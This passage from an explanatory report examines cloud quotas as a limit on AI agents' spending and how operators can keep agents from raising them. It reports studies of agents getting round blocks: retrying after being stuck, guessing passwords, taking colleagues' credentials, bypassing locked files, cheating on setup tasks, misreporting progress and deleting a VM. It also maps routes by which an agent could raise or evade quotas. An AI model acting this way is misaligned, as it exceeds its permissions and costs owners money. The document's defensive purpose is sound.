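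| Coverage | On-demand machine quotas | Some adjustable quotas | Many quotas, including processors and GPUs |
| Size of each increase | Not stated | Not stated | Typically 10–20% |

For ordinary EC2 machines, AWS says only that it constantly monitors use in each region and raises limits automatically. Customers can't predict from this when an increase will come or how large it will be.

In November 2025, AWS announced automatic adjustment as an addition to its usage notifications (AWS, 2025). Customers who choose this mode let AWS submit quota requests for them without a support case. The mode can take up to 24 hours to start working, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*. Automatic requests may face stricter approval criteria than manual ones, and AWS gives no detailed reason when it refuses one. The customer can then request the same quota manually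 and may succeed. Operators have to check the console to see whether the feature covers machine quotas in their account and region.

In an early test of AWS's automatic quota adjustment, Wittig (2026, *How to Monitor and Auto Adjust AWS Service Quotas?*) filled a quota of 50 on AppSync, a service for connecting applications to data, but AWS didn't raise it. Wittig also found that the feature took one to three hours to detect a full quota and couldn't adjust any DynamoDB quotas, even though AWS approves manual requests for some of them within minutes. The AppSync result comes from a single test, and AWS may have fixed the problem since.

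Some customers write their own software to request increases when use is high. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* advises testing this software carefully because of the risk of "runaway action such as a growth feedback loop". An agent could cause such a loop if its machines fill the quota, the software requests more, and the agent fills that too.

Google's adjuster covers more of the quotas that matter for spending. These include quotas on processors, virtual machines, individual GPU models and total GPUs across all regions. It also covers requests per minute to AI models, so it can loosen a limit on model spending as well as on machines. Once someone turns it on for a project, it applies to every supported quota, including any that Google adds later.

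Google offers the adjuster only to projects with enough usage history, and can refuse the increases it requests. The adjuster does not change any quota that the customer has capped manually. It also never lowers a quota, so a project keeps the higher limit after a busy period ends.

If an account's GPU quota is 0, someone has to request the first GPU. Quota increases based on use can't help, because the account can't use any GPUs and a percentage increase on zero is still zero.

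### How far can a busy account's quota rise?

The answer depends on whether the account's use stays the same or grows with the quota. Suppose an account steadily uses 90 of its 100 vCPUs, AWS's auto-adjust mode covers that quota, and each approved request adds 10% (an assumed figure, since AWS doesn't state how large its increases are).

1. Use is at 90%, above the 80% threshold, so the quota rises to 110.
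2. Use is now at 82%, still above the threshold, so the quota rises to 121.
3. Use is now at 74%, and the increases stop.

The owner ends up with 21 more vCPUs of quota, which would cost $1.06 an hour at the m7i price if an agent used them all. If usage stays steady, the increases stop once the quota is at least 1.25 times the number of vCPUs in use.

There is no such stopping point if the agent fills each increase. If Q₀ is the starting quota, g the size of each step and n the number of approved increases, the quota becomes

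Qₙ = Q₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

The next table applies Google's typical range of 10–20% to a starting quota of 100 vCPUs. It uses the m7i price again and assumes Google approves every step.

| Increases | Quota with 10% steps | Cost per hour | Quota with 20% steps | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $5.04 | 100 | $5.04 |
| 5 | 161 | $8.11 | 249 | $12.55 |
| 10 | 259 | $13.05 | 619 | $31.20 |
| 20 | 673 | $33.92 | 3,834 | $193.23 |

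A quota more than doubles after four increases of 20% or eight of 10%. Google doesn't state how much time passes between steps, so twenty increases could take weeks or years. AWS publishes neither the size nor the timing of the steps for EC2.

If increases come monthly, a runaway agent that loops for one night gains nothing from them, but one that wastes machines for a year could raise the quota considerably. The owner might then mistake the higher limit for a sign of healthy growth.

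### What does the review test?

The documented criteria mostly reflect the provider's own concerns: whether it has the hardware, whether the account has valid billing, and whether the customer has a record of normal use. These checks are sensible, and a refusal for any reason can also protect the customer from a GPU bill.

The provider can't tell whether the increase fits the customer's plans. AWS records the account and identity that sent a request, which shows whose credentials the requester used but not whether a manager agreed. Whoever makes the request also writes the justification and, on Google, supplies the contact address. A language model can easily write a convincing paragraph about a research project.

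Suppose AWS receives a request from a company's account for 192 vCPUs of P-family quota, enough for one machine with eight H100s. The company may have budgeted $39,629 to run the machine for a month, or an agent may have misread its task and decided that it needs the machine. The account's history, its billing and AWS's stock of GPUs are the same in both cases, so AWS has no basis for deciding differently unless the agent's explanation reveals the mistake.

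A good record makes approval more likely in both cases, so refusals give the most protection on new accounts and the least on long-established ones.

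## What do agents do when a quota blocks them?

Nobody seems to have directly measured what agents do when a quota blocks them. In the clearest published example, GPT-5 met an Azure quota of 0, tried other kinds of hosting, then stopped and told the user what was missing. But in tests with other obstacles, such as locked files, many agents kept trying long after they had seen enough to know they couldn't succeed, and some tried to get around the restriction.

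### Error messages for quotas, throttling and shortages

| Problem | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota full | VcpuLimitExceeded, InstanceLimitExceeded | QUOTA_EXCEEDED | OperationNotAllowed, ResourceQuotaExceeded | Stop and report |
| Requests too fast | RequestLimitExceeded | rateLimitExceeded | TooManyRequests | Wait, then retry with growing delays |
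| No free hardware | InsufficientInstanceCapacity | ZONE_RESOURCE_POOL_EXHAUSTED | AllocationFailed | Retry later a few times, then report |

Retrying can get past throttling or a hardware shortage, but rarely a full quota.

The agent has to read the name of the error, because the HTTP status code, the three-digit number in every web reply, can mislead it. Programs commonly retry after a 429, which by convention means "too many requests", and treat 401 and 403 as permission problems. AWS uses 400-series codes for a full quota and 500-series codes for throttling and shortages. But Google returns 429 for a full quota, according to Google Cloud's *Errors when creating VMs*, and 403 for too many operations at once, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Compute Engine concurrent operations quota*. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript in which Azure's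 web hosting service returned 401 for a full quota. A simple retry rule would repeat a request that can't succeed on Google Cloud, and an agent on Azure might look for better credentials.

Cloud providers write their advice on quota errors for customers who can decide to spend more. AWS tells them to increase the limit and try again, and Google tells them to request a higher limit. One message in Microsoft Azure's *Resolve errors for resource quotas* reads "please delete some resources of this type before creating a new one". An agent may treat that advice as the next step in its task, without weighing it as a human owner can.

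When resources are short, Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting resource availability errors* suggests trying again later, then trying another zone or region, then a different machine type, and finally another purchasing option, such as spot. Google orders these by how much they disrupt the work, which has little to do with cost. One of its examples replaces 80 machines of 224 vCPUs with 160 machines of 128 vCPUs, for 14% more vCPUs in total.

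The error can also change from one attempt to the next. In the forum post *Quota 'GPUS_ALL_REGIONS' exceeded. Limit*, a customer tried to start a GPU machine on Google Cloud in several regions. Some regions had no hardware free, while others returned an error that listed the total GPU quota as "0.0 globally". An agent could mistake the new message for progress and keep trying other regions in vain.

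### What an agent can do next

| Response | Does it fit what the operator probably wants? | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | Yes, in nearly every case | Delay, plus charges for anything already running |
| Choose a smaller machine | Yes, if the job still works on it | A slower job that runs longer |
| Delete something to make room | Only if the agent made it for this task and nobody needs it | Lost data or an outage |
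| Change region or service | Unclear | Another full quota's worth of spending, and perhaps data in a country that the owner's contracts rule out |
| Request an increase | Unclear | A higher limit that outlasts the task |
| Repeat the same call | Harmless but usually pointless | Charges for the AI model, and lost time |

It is hard to judge whether an agent should change region or request more quota, because the error looks the same whether the operator chose the limit or has never heard of it. An operator who kept an account at 5 vCPUs on purpose wants the agent to stop there, but one who never raised the default may be happy for it to use a neighboring region. A wrong guess can be expensive, since a new AWS account limited to 5 vCPUs in each region can run 85 across all 17 default regions. An agent with other credentials might also use a smaller GPU cloud, where the hyperscalers' quotas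 don't apply.

Repeating the call works if a colleague shuts down a machine in the meantime, but the agent then takes quota that the colleague may have freed for something more important.

### Deleting resources to free quota

Deletion is the most dangerous response because a limit on spending can then lead to the loss of data, however valuable. Agents have the most reason to delete machines on Azure, where stopping a machine doesn't free its quota. On AWS and Google Cloud, an agent can stop a machine instead, which keeps the permanent disks but interrupts the machine's work. AWS's limit of 40 databases per region is riskier because the agent would have to delete a database to free up space for another. It might pick one that nobody has opened for eleven months and erase records that the company needs for its annual accounts. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues report that GPT-5 wrongly deleted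 a virtual machine during their Azure tests, though they don't connect this to a quota.

### GPT-5 and a quota of zero

*TheMCPCompany* is a benchmark that gives an agent access to a simulated software company and a real Azure subscription. Almost 17,000 of its 18,505 tools control Azure. The researchers, from Brown University and Microsoft, tested six models on ten simple Azure tasks, such as deleting a particular resource, and seven harder ones. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each completed nine of the simple tasks but only one of the harder ones.

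One of the hard tasks was to set up an Azure process that copied each new database record to storage. GPT-5 created the storage, then requested a standard hosting plan in the East US region. Azure rejected the request because the quota was 0 and the plan needed 1. The error message included the smallest new limit to request. GPT-5 then tried a web app and a serverless plan, but both failed, the serverless plan because of another quota. GPT-5 ended the task with a report that listed what it had created and what remained, and gave the East US quota as the reason the work was unfinished.

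That is close to ideal for an owner worried about the bill, but Esfandiarpoor and colleagues count it as a failure because GPT-5 didn't try another region or another kind of resource. Their judgment is reasonable. In another transcript of the same task, the database is in East US 2, so moving the process there would have put it next to its data. Their prompt also told the agent to try three or four approaches before giving up. But a developer who trains agents on scores like these will reward them for getting around quotas.

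Opus 4.1 failed twice to deploy the process on Azure, then ran it on its own machine. It reported the task as completed but noted that the process wasn't on Azure. The researchers shortened the error messages in this transcript, so it's unclear whether a quota caused the failures.

One task with two models from 2025 is weak evidence about current agents, and benchmarks for infrastructure code don't supply the missing evidence. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) grades 100 AWS programming tasks with unit tests. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses an emulated cloud to study code for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files. An agent is unlikely to hit a real quota in either.

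### Agents blocked by something else

The remaining evidence is indirect, because it comes from coding agents that met locked files, broken environments or blocked networks.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, ran eight models on software repair tasks and planted one of twelve faults in most of the 19,371 runs. The fault closest to a full quota was a disk with no space left. When only outside help could fix a fault, agents had enough evidence of this after about 7.5 steps, but then made 38.9 more tool calls on average. Adding a tool that ended the run and sent a report to a human made a large difference.

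| Runs that needed outside help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average calls after enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that used up all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after enough evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Unsafe requests included guessing administrator passwords and reading protected credentials. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The main concern is what an agent with cloud credentials tries during the extra calls. The calls alone would hardly affect a cloud bill, since 38.9 calls at five seconds each take just over three minutes.

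An agent's behavior also depends on its model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra never used up their 80 steps, even without the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B had the tool but sent a report in only 19.7% of the runs where it should have.

Agents retry some refused actions much more than others. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes 2,051 trials in a restricted environment. In about a third of them, the agent was blocked at least once. Trials with a network block averaged 10.5 refusals, compared with 1.4 for trials where privileges were refused. This may be because a blocked network can look like a temporary fault. If so, agents would probably give up sooner on a quota error that is clearly permanent.

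Other agents try to get around the restriction. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had another model steer each one into an awkward situation. In one scenario, the agent's own credentials failed while a colleague's were in a nearby file. The three models they tested took the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions. Doing the same could get an agent past a quota, because each account has its own quota.

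Lim and Neo also had the agents try to edit a locked file. After a written instruction banned bypassing the lock, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing it entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. They also quote OpenAI on cases where GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the user's authorization to keep a task running", for example by copying access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job.

Agents can also stop too early. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can get published research software to run, found that the agent ended the run itself in 102 of 181 failures. The paper attributes these failures to poor judgement about whether the work was complete.

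### Microsoft's advice to agents

Microsoft's *Azure Quotas* is a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. The directory skills.sh lists 257,700 installs. Microsoft tells agents to follow the instructions exactly. When a quota is full, they should request an increase or choose a different region. The skill includes a script that compares quotas across four regions and a sample command that sets a quota to 500. Microsoft also recommends requesting 20% more than the immediate need.

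Microsoft says one purpose of quotas is to prevent accidental over-provisioning, yet its entry for a full quota doesn't mention checking with the user. The entry's advice is good for an agent whose owner wants the machines, but a runaway agent could follow it to get past the limit.

### A half-finished deployment

When a quota blocks a request, resources the agent has already created can keep running. Suppose an agent on a new AWS account uses a CloudFormation template to create a load balancer and two web servers with 8 vCPUs each.

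1. CloudFormation creates the load balancer, which the vCPU quota doesn't cover.
2. CloudFormation requests the servers, and AWS refuses both because 8 exceeds the quota of 5.
3. The deployment fails, and by default CloudFormation rolls it back by deleting the load balancer.

A standard load balancer for web traffic costs $0.0225 an hour in Northern Virginia, before any charge for traffic.

| After the refusal | What happens to the load balancer | Cost over 30 days |
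|---|---|---|
| Rollback works | CloudFormation deletes it | A few cents |
| The agent had disabled rollback | It stays | $16.20 plus traffic |
| Rollback fails | It stays until someone deletes it | Up to $16.20 plus traffic |

An agent might disable rollback for a good reason, such as to inspect what went wrong. Rollback can fail if the agent's credentials don't allow deletion, so an operator who forbids deletion to protect data may also prevent the removal of resources left by failed deployments. CloudFormation also keeps any resource that the template marks for retention, a common setting for databases.

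If the agent disables rollback and keeps trying under new names, much as the DN42 agent accumulated copies of its template, each attempt leaves another load balancer and the cost grows. Red Hat lists a default limit of 50 load balancers per region, which would cost $1.13 an hour, or $810 over 30 days. In all 17 default regions, 850 load balancers would cost $19.13 an hour, more than four times as much as all the machines that the vCPU quotas allow. A new account may have a lower limit on load balancers, but the vCPU quota would not restrict them.

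Terraform and Azure's Resource Manager leave finished resources in place by default when a later step fails. Terraform records what it has created, so if it built a load balancer before the failure, running the same code again normally reuses it. An agent that lost this record or started over would create a second one.

### Making it easy to stop

Giving agents a way to report a problem doesn't always stop them from cheating. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes setup tasks that two models couldn't complete honestly. With no special instructions, both cheated in all 16 runs, and adding a complaint box changed nothing. A prompt adapted from ImpossibleBench, an earlier test with unsolvable tasks, cut cheating to 3 runs for Qwen3.5-Plus and none for GPT-5.6 Luna. With both that prompt and a complaint box that ended the run when used, neither model cheated.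 Most of the improvement came from the prompt, though 16 runs per condition is a small sample.

The tone of the instruction may matter as well. One of the prompts in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) calls raising a problem "a normal and expected part of responsible operation". An operator could apply these ideas to quotas with an instruction like this:

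> If a provider refuses a request because a quota is full, stop creating resources and call the hand-over tool. Do not delete anything to make room. Do not switch region, service or account, and do not request more quota. Stopping here is a normal and correct result. In your report, name the quota, list everything you created that is still running, and say what remains to be done. If the problem is throttling or a hardware shortage, wait and retry up to five times before handing over.

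The retries are there because agents with a hand-over tool sometimes use it too soon. Chen and colleagues found ten runs in which an agent handed over a temporary fault. The list of running resources is there because they also found that 35.7% of the reports didn't fully describe the agent's own progress. In the cloud, that omission costs money because the owner doesn't know what to delete.

The operator can also put software between the agent and the provider that replaces the provider's advice to request more quota:

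> All 5 vCPUs in this region's quota are in use. Retrying will not help, and the account owner has not approved more. The agent should call the hand-over tool now.

This wording is untested on quota errors, but an operator can easily test it. A new AWS account can't launch any GPU machines, so the operator can give the agent a job that needs one and watch what it does next.

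## Should an agent be allowed to request or approve an increase?

It is useful to let an agent read quotas and draft requests for increases, but a person, or a program that enforces a fixed ceiling, should decide which requests go to the provider. An agent may already be able to submit requests even if no one chose to allow it, because several broad roles include that permission. If the provider approves small increases automatically, an agent that can submit requests can in effect approve those increases itself.

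### Reading, drafting, submitting and approving

An agent reads a quota by looking up its value and how much of it is in use. It drafts a request, which requires only read permission, by choosing the quota, region and new value and writing down the reason. It submits the request by sending it to the provider. Approval here means agreement from someone in the customer's own organisation before the provider decides.

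| Power | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | GetServiceQuota, ListServiceQuotas | Quota Viewer role | Reader role |
| Submit | RequestServiceQuotaIncrease | serviceusage.quotas.update and cloudquotas.quotas.update | Microsoft.Quota/quotas/write, or serviceLimits/write in an older interface |

Approval isn't in the table because the providers leave it to the customer. Anyone with permission to request an increase can do so without a colleague's agreement.

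AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Service Quotas* also lists actions that can raise quotas indirectly. StartAutoManagement turns on automatic quota management for an account, and UpdateAutoManagement changes which quotas are exempt. KINTO Technologies (2025), a software company in the Toyota group, published a single command that switches on automatic increases for an account in one region. Another action adds a quota to a request template, and a fourth links the template to an organisation. AWS recommends templates for setting up new accounts, so an agent that edited one could raise the starting quotas of future accounts. An agent can also use the action in AWS's *create_support_case* to escalate its own pending request to support staff.

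On Google Cloud, the permission to update quotas lets an agent request increases and turn on the quota adjuster, which requests increases as use grows. The agent can also undo a cap set by its owner. An owner caps a quota by setting it below the default, and Google Cloud removes the cap when someone sets the value back to the default or higher.

Azure has two interfaces for quota requests, each with its own permission. Microsoft still documents the older interface, so an agent could use it to request an increase if a rule blocks only the newer permission.

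### Broad roles that include the power

| Ready-made role or policy | Provider | Can its holder submit a request? |
|---|---|---|
| PowerUserAccess | AWS | Yes |
| ServiceQuotasFullAccess | AWS | Yes |
| ServiceQuotasReadOnlyAccess | AWS | No |
| Owner, Editor, Service Usage Admin, Quota Administrator | Google Cloud | Yes |
| Quota Viewer | Google Cloud | No |
| Contributor | Azure | Yes, in the web portal |
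| Quota Request Operator | Azure | Yes, and can open support tickets |

The first row is the easiest to overlook. AWS's *PowerUserAccess* policy allows every action except those on users, organisations and account settings, and it allows a few of those too. This lets an agent request a quota increase, but an operator could read the whole policy and miss that because the word "quota" never appears. The policy does stop the agent from enabling new regions.

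AWS's ServiceQuotasFullAccess policy includes permission to delete usage alarms, so an agent with this policy could raise a quota and remove the alarm that would have warned its owner.

On Google Cloud, the Editor role is enough to request a quota increase. A project's Owner can also give others the Quota Administrator role, and Google Cloud says that someone who holds that role for a folder can change quotas in every project inside it. Denying quota permissions to an agent with the Owner role may not achieve much, since the agent could grant the Quota Administrator role to another identity it controls.

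Microsoft's Azure *Quickstart* lists only the Contributor role as a requirement for requesting an increase in the portal. The instructions for requesting one from a program specify the Quota Request Operator role, which operators can assign to applications as well as people. It would be unwise to assume that a program's request will fail if the agent has only the Contributor role.

Customers can also grant a supplier permission to request increases. ProsperOps, which manages cloud discounts, asks Azure customers to give it the Quota Request Operator role on the root management group, the level above all their subscriptions.

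An agent can also gain the power to request or approve an increase by using a person's signed-in session. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was signed in to AWS while doing design work with an agent. The agent issued AWS commands through that session, although nobody had told it to. The story comes from the chief executive of HYPR, whose product blocked the commands and went on sale the day the article appeared. It is still plausible, and an agent using an engineer's session has whatever quota permissions the engineer has.

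### Can the providers' own assistants submit requests?

Microsoft goes furthest by telling agents to request quota increases themselves. Its *Azure Quotas* skill is part of a bundle that Microsoft (2026) released so that coding agents could carry out work on Azure as well as explain it. An agent with the skill loads its instructions when a conversation mentions "quota exceeded" or a quota increase. Microsoft tells the agent to submit the request from the command line and to avoid Microsoft's MCP server for quotas, which it calls unreliable.

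Azure Copilot, the assistant in Azure's portal, has agents in preview that Microsoft says can take actions on a user's behalf. Copilot can also prepare a support request, which the user confirms before it goes out.

Amazon Q Developer, AWS's assistant, drafts a support case from the user's conversation and includes the recent messages, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Q Developer to chat with Support*. Customers can request quota through support, so this is a possible route to an increase. AWS's MCP server is a more direct route, because the operations it can call presumably include quota requests. On Google Cloud, an agent with a terminal and the right permissions can request an increase with the ordinary command-line tool.

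### The case for letting an agent ask

Suppose an agent needs 64 vCPUs for a two-hour job, but its new AWS account has a quota of 5. The job would cost $6.45 at the m7i price used earlier.

The best reason to let the agent submit the request is that work wouldn't stall while people sleep. If the quota blocks a job at 11 p.m. and a colleague sends the request at 9 a.m., the company loses ten hours over $6.45. Azure usually answers within minutes, so an agent that could submit the request itself might have finished the job there by 1:30 a.m.

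On AWS the gain is less certain. The new quota would be almost 13 times the old one, so AWS may not treat it as a small increase, and a staff review can take a couple of days. Even modest requests sometimes go to staff. In a 2019 example from AWS, a request to raise a quota from 5 public IP addresses to 10 became a support case about four seconds after submission.

If the review takes two days, the agent would do better to start work within its existing quota than to wait. One machine with 4 vCPUs could finish the job in 32 hours for the same $6.45, provided the software can run on fewer processors.

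Supporters can also argue that agents write better requests, because the agent already has the details of which quota blocked it, in which region, and how many vCPUs the job needs, while a colleague would have to look them up. This is a reason to let the agent draft requests, but little reason to let it send them, since a person can submit the draft.

The provider's review is a second check only if someone in the company has already reviewed the request. It's also a weak check in this case, because a request for 64 ordinary vCPUs wouldn't stand out on any of the provider's published criteria.

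### The case against

A quota does little to restrain an agent that can raise it. With a quota of 5 vCPUs, an agent stuck in a loop can spend at most $181 on m7i machines in one region over 30 days. With 64 vCPUs, it can spend $2,322, and if it can keep requesting increases, its spending is limited only by what the provider will approve. A company that could absorb a $2,322 loss might reasonably take that risk for one job, which is a better argument for capping what the agent may request than for banning requests entirely.

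The provider also doesn't know whether the owner kept the quota at 5 on purpose, and often the agent doesn't either. But the owner can settle this with one sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "You may use up to 64 vCPUs for this job."

The objection that increases tend to last is harder to answer. The agent needs 64 vCPUs for only two of the about 720 hours in a month. For the rest of the month, the higher quota does nothing for the owner, but a runaway agent or a thief can use it. If the agent gets similar increases for jobs in ten regions, the account ends up with 640 vCPUs of quota that nobody decided it should have. An instruction to the agent can't fix this, because the agent may no longer be running once the job is over, so someone has to remember to lower the quota.

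However, an agent that is banned from requesting a higher quota in one region could instead run 4 vCPUs in each of 16 regions, for a total of 64. This works only if the job can be split into 16 parts, but the owner then has to find machines in 16 regions. An operator who forbids requests should also forbid spreading work across regions to get around the quota.

### How a growth feedback loop starts

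AWS's warning about a "growth feedback loop" concerns software that requests quota increases automatically. AWS suggests such software for business-critical workloads, and a two-hour job is unlikely to qualify. It also tells customers to test the software outside their production accounts, with low thresholds that trigger it early.

Suppose the company has software that asks AWS to double the quota whenever it is full.

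1. The agent gets its 64 vCPUs and starts the job.
2. A faulty status check tells the agent that the job has died, so it tries to launch a second copy. AWS refuses, because the first copy is still running.
3. The software finds the quota full and requests 128. AWS approves.
4. The second copy starts, the status check fails again, and the agent tries to launch two more.

After four doublings, the quota is 1,024 vCPUs. If the agent fills it, the machines cost $51.61 an hour, for a job that should have cost $6.45 in total. Every request in the loop is accurate because the quota is full each time. A threshold based on usage can't stop the loop, since the agent creates the usage, but a fixed ceiling or a limit of one increase per job can.

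### Three ways to arrange it

The table compares three arrangements for the two-hour job, starting at 11 p.m. The staff times are guesses, and the spending figures cover m7i machines in one region over 30 days.

| | No request permission | Agent drafts, person submits | Automatic submission up to 64 vCPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the provider gets the request | Until morning, plus time to write it | Until morning, plus time to read it | Seconds |
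| Most the agent could spend | $181 | $181 before approval, $2,322 after | $2,322 |
| Staff time per request | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | None after the initial setup |
| Main weakness | Jobs wait, and staff may guess at the details | A busy person may approve without reading | A mistaken request below the ceiling goes through |

For most operators, the best default is for the agent to draft requests and a person to submit them. This keeps most of the benefit of a well-written request and adds only a night's delay and five minutes of someone's time compared with automatic submission. Automatic submission makes sense for a team whose agents run jobs like this every week. An agent that has no reason to order large machines doesn't need to submit requests.

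AWS permissions alone can't enforce the ceiling. An operator can restrict an agent's requests to one service or one quota, but AWS has no permission condition that limits the value requested, so an agent allowed to request 64 vCPUs can also request 6,400.

The operator therefore has to put a small program between the agent and AWS to hold the permission and receive the agent's requests. The program should check the new total in each AWS request and add up the quotas across all regions. A ceiling of 64 vCPUs per region would allow 1,088 across the 17 default regions, costing up to $54.84 an hour, or $39,481 over 30 days.

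Google Cloud suits the drafting arrangement well. According to its *Cloud Quotas API overview*, customers can describe their quotas in a file and keep it under version control, which records every change. An agent could propose a change to the file, and a person could review it like any other code change before a program submits it.

On Azure, a quota group can provide a similar check. Staff with the GroupQuota Request Operator role ask Microsoft for a shared pool, and once it is approved, they can distribute cores to subscriptions themselves. They could get the pool approved in advance and give the agent's subscription 64 vCPUs when it needs them, without involving the agent in either step.

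### A rule that denies the power

In all three arrangements, the agent's own credentials should not allow it to submit requests. This AWS policy removes that permission even if a broad policy such as PowerUserAccess grants it, because a denial in AWS overrides a grant.

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease",
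      "servicequotas:StartAutoManagement",
      "servicequotas:UpdateAutoManagement",
      "servicequotas:PutServiceQuotaIncreaseRequestIntoTemplate",
      "servicequotas:AssociateServiceQuotaTemplate",
      "servicequotas:CreateSupportCase",
      "support:CreateCase"
    ],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

Denying the last action also stops the agent from opening support cases about anything else. An operator who wants the agent to report faults to AWS could remove that line and accept that the agent might ask for quota in a support case.

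The rule works best on a role that only the agent uses, because if the agent shares a person's credentials, the rule blocks the person too. AWS offers a partial solution. Calls through the MCP servers it manages carry a mark named aws:ViaAWSMCPService, and AWS shows how to deny only marked calls. But an agent that runs commands in a terminal, like the one in HYPR's story, doesn't go through those servers, so its calls don't have the mark. AWS says that MCP servers customers run themselves don't add it automatically either.

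Operators who wrote rules for an earlier version of AWS's server should check whether those rules deny actions whose names begin with "aws-mcp", because AWS warns that these denials no longer have any effect.

On Google Cloud, the operator can give the agent a custom role without the two update permissions. On Azure, the custom role should leave out the write permissions for both quota interfaces and the permission to open support tickets.

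### Why denial doesn't freeze the quota

The rule stops requests from the agent, but not automatic increases based on use. In auto-adjust mode, for example, AWS submits the requests itself, regardless of the agent's permissions.

An agent under the rule can therefore still raise its quota by keeping it fully used. To prevent this, the operator also has to leave the optional features off, exclude the important quotas from them or, on Google Cloud, cap those quotas manually. These steps don't affect the built-in growth of AWS's on-demand machine quotas.

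Automatic growth wouldn't have helped with the two-hour job, though, because going from 5 vCPUs to 64 takes 14 increases of 20% each.

### What the approver should see

A person can't judge a request that says only "raise the quota from 5 to 64". The draft for the two-hour job might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quota and region | Standard on-demand vCPUs, Northern Virginia only |
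| Change | From 5 to 64 |
| Expected cost | $6.45 |
| Cost at full use | $3.23 an hour, $77 a day, $2,322 over 30 days |
| Duration | Two hours, starting on approval |
| Date for reversal | The day after the job, with the name of the person responsible |
| If refused | Run on 4 vCPUs for 32 hours, for $6.45 |

The cost at full use matters more than the expected cost, because the expected cost is right only if the agent has understood the job. Both figures here use the m7i price, so an approver who wants the true maximum should ask for a figure based on the most expensive machines the quota covers. A program should fill in these rows from the provider's price list, because an agent that has misread its task may also misjudge the cost.

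A second AI agent could check the draft request for mistakes, such as leaving out the region or asking for an increase when the job would fit within the existing quota. It shouldn't give the final approval, because it can't tell any better than the first agent whether the owner wants to spend the money.

The approver should also check that someone can reverse the increase. Microsoft, for example, says its interface for quota requests does not support reductions, so a reversal date on the form may be hard to keep on Azure.

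## Do quotas matter when GPUs are scarce?

Quotas still matter when GPUs are scarce, because a shortage may only delay an agent, while its quota limits how many GPUs it can take once they become free. GPUs were hard to rent at short notice for much of 2026, but an agent that keeps requesting them overnight can still get every GPU its quota allows when nobody is watching.

### Permission to ask and a machine to receive

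A quota lets a customer request a machine, but the provider must also have one free. Google Cloud says quotas "don't guarantee that resources are always available". A project may have quota left for a region and still fail to get a machine in a particular zone (a separate part of the region) because none are left there. Microsoft warns that an Azure machine type can be available on demand when no spot machines are left, because spot machines come from their own pool.

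The most an agent can launch is whichever is smaller:

largest launch = min(quota left, free GPUs)

The table applies this to an agent that wants 64 GPUs and will accept fewer.

| Quota left | Free GPUs | Most it can launch | Which limit binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100 | 64 | Neither |
| 64 | 40 | 40 | Capacity |
| 16 | 100 | 16 | Quota |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | Capacity now, quota once 16 are free |

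In the last row, a higher quota would have no effect today, but it would let the agent take more GPUs if another customer released a large cluster.

### How scarce were GPUs in 2026?

By March 2026, the most popular GPUs were close to impossible to rent. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes on-demand GPUs of every type as sold out. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

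SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it gains from interest in the shortage. But AWS's own prices are also evidence of a shortage. AWS adjusts the price of Capacity Blocks, its prepaid GPU reservations, according to supply and demand. The table shows hourly prices for machines with eight H200s.

| Machine and place | Before January 2026 | After the January rise | From July 2026 | Total rise |
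|---|---|---|---|---|
| p5e.48xlarge, most regions | $34.61 | $39.80 | $47.76 | 38% |
| p5e.48xlarge, Northern California | $43.26 | $49.75 | $47.76 | 10% |
| p5en.48xlarge, outside the US | $36.18 | $41.61 | $49.93 | 38% |

The earlier prices come from ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* and the July prices from AWS. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) puts the July increase at about 20%, but the p5e price in Northern California fell slightly.

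*Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that the company wouldn't be able to meet all its demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. This was despite a plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026, a figure also given in *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (Collins, 2026). In October, Jassy said 2026 was sold out and 2027 "largely sold out", but The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* also quotes him as saying that AWS always leaves some capacity for on-demand use. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has indicated supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand next year.

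Most of this evidence concerns AWS or the market as a whole, with much less on Google and Microsoft. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) mentions users who reported similar constraints at other providers. SemiAnalysis names the H100, H200 and B200 as the hardest GPUs to find in March, but doesn't break its findings down by region. Nobody seems to have published a measured success rate for GPU launches at any hyperscaler, so we can't say how often an agent's request would fail.

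### Why a shortage is an unreliable brake

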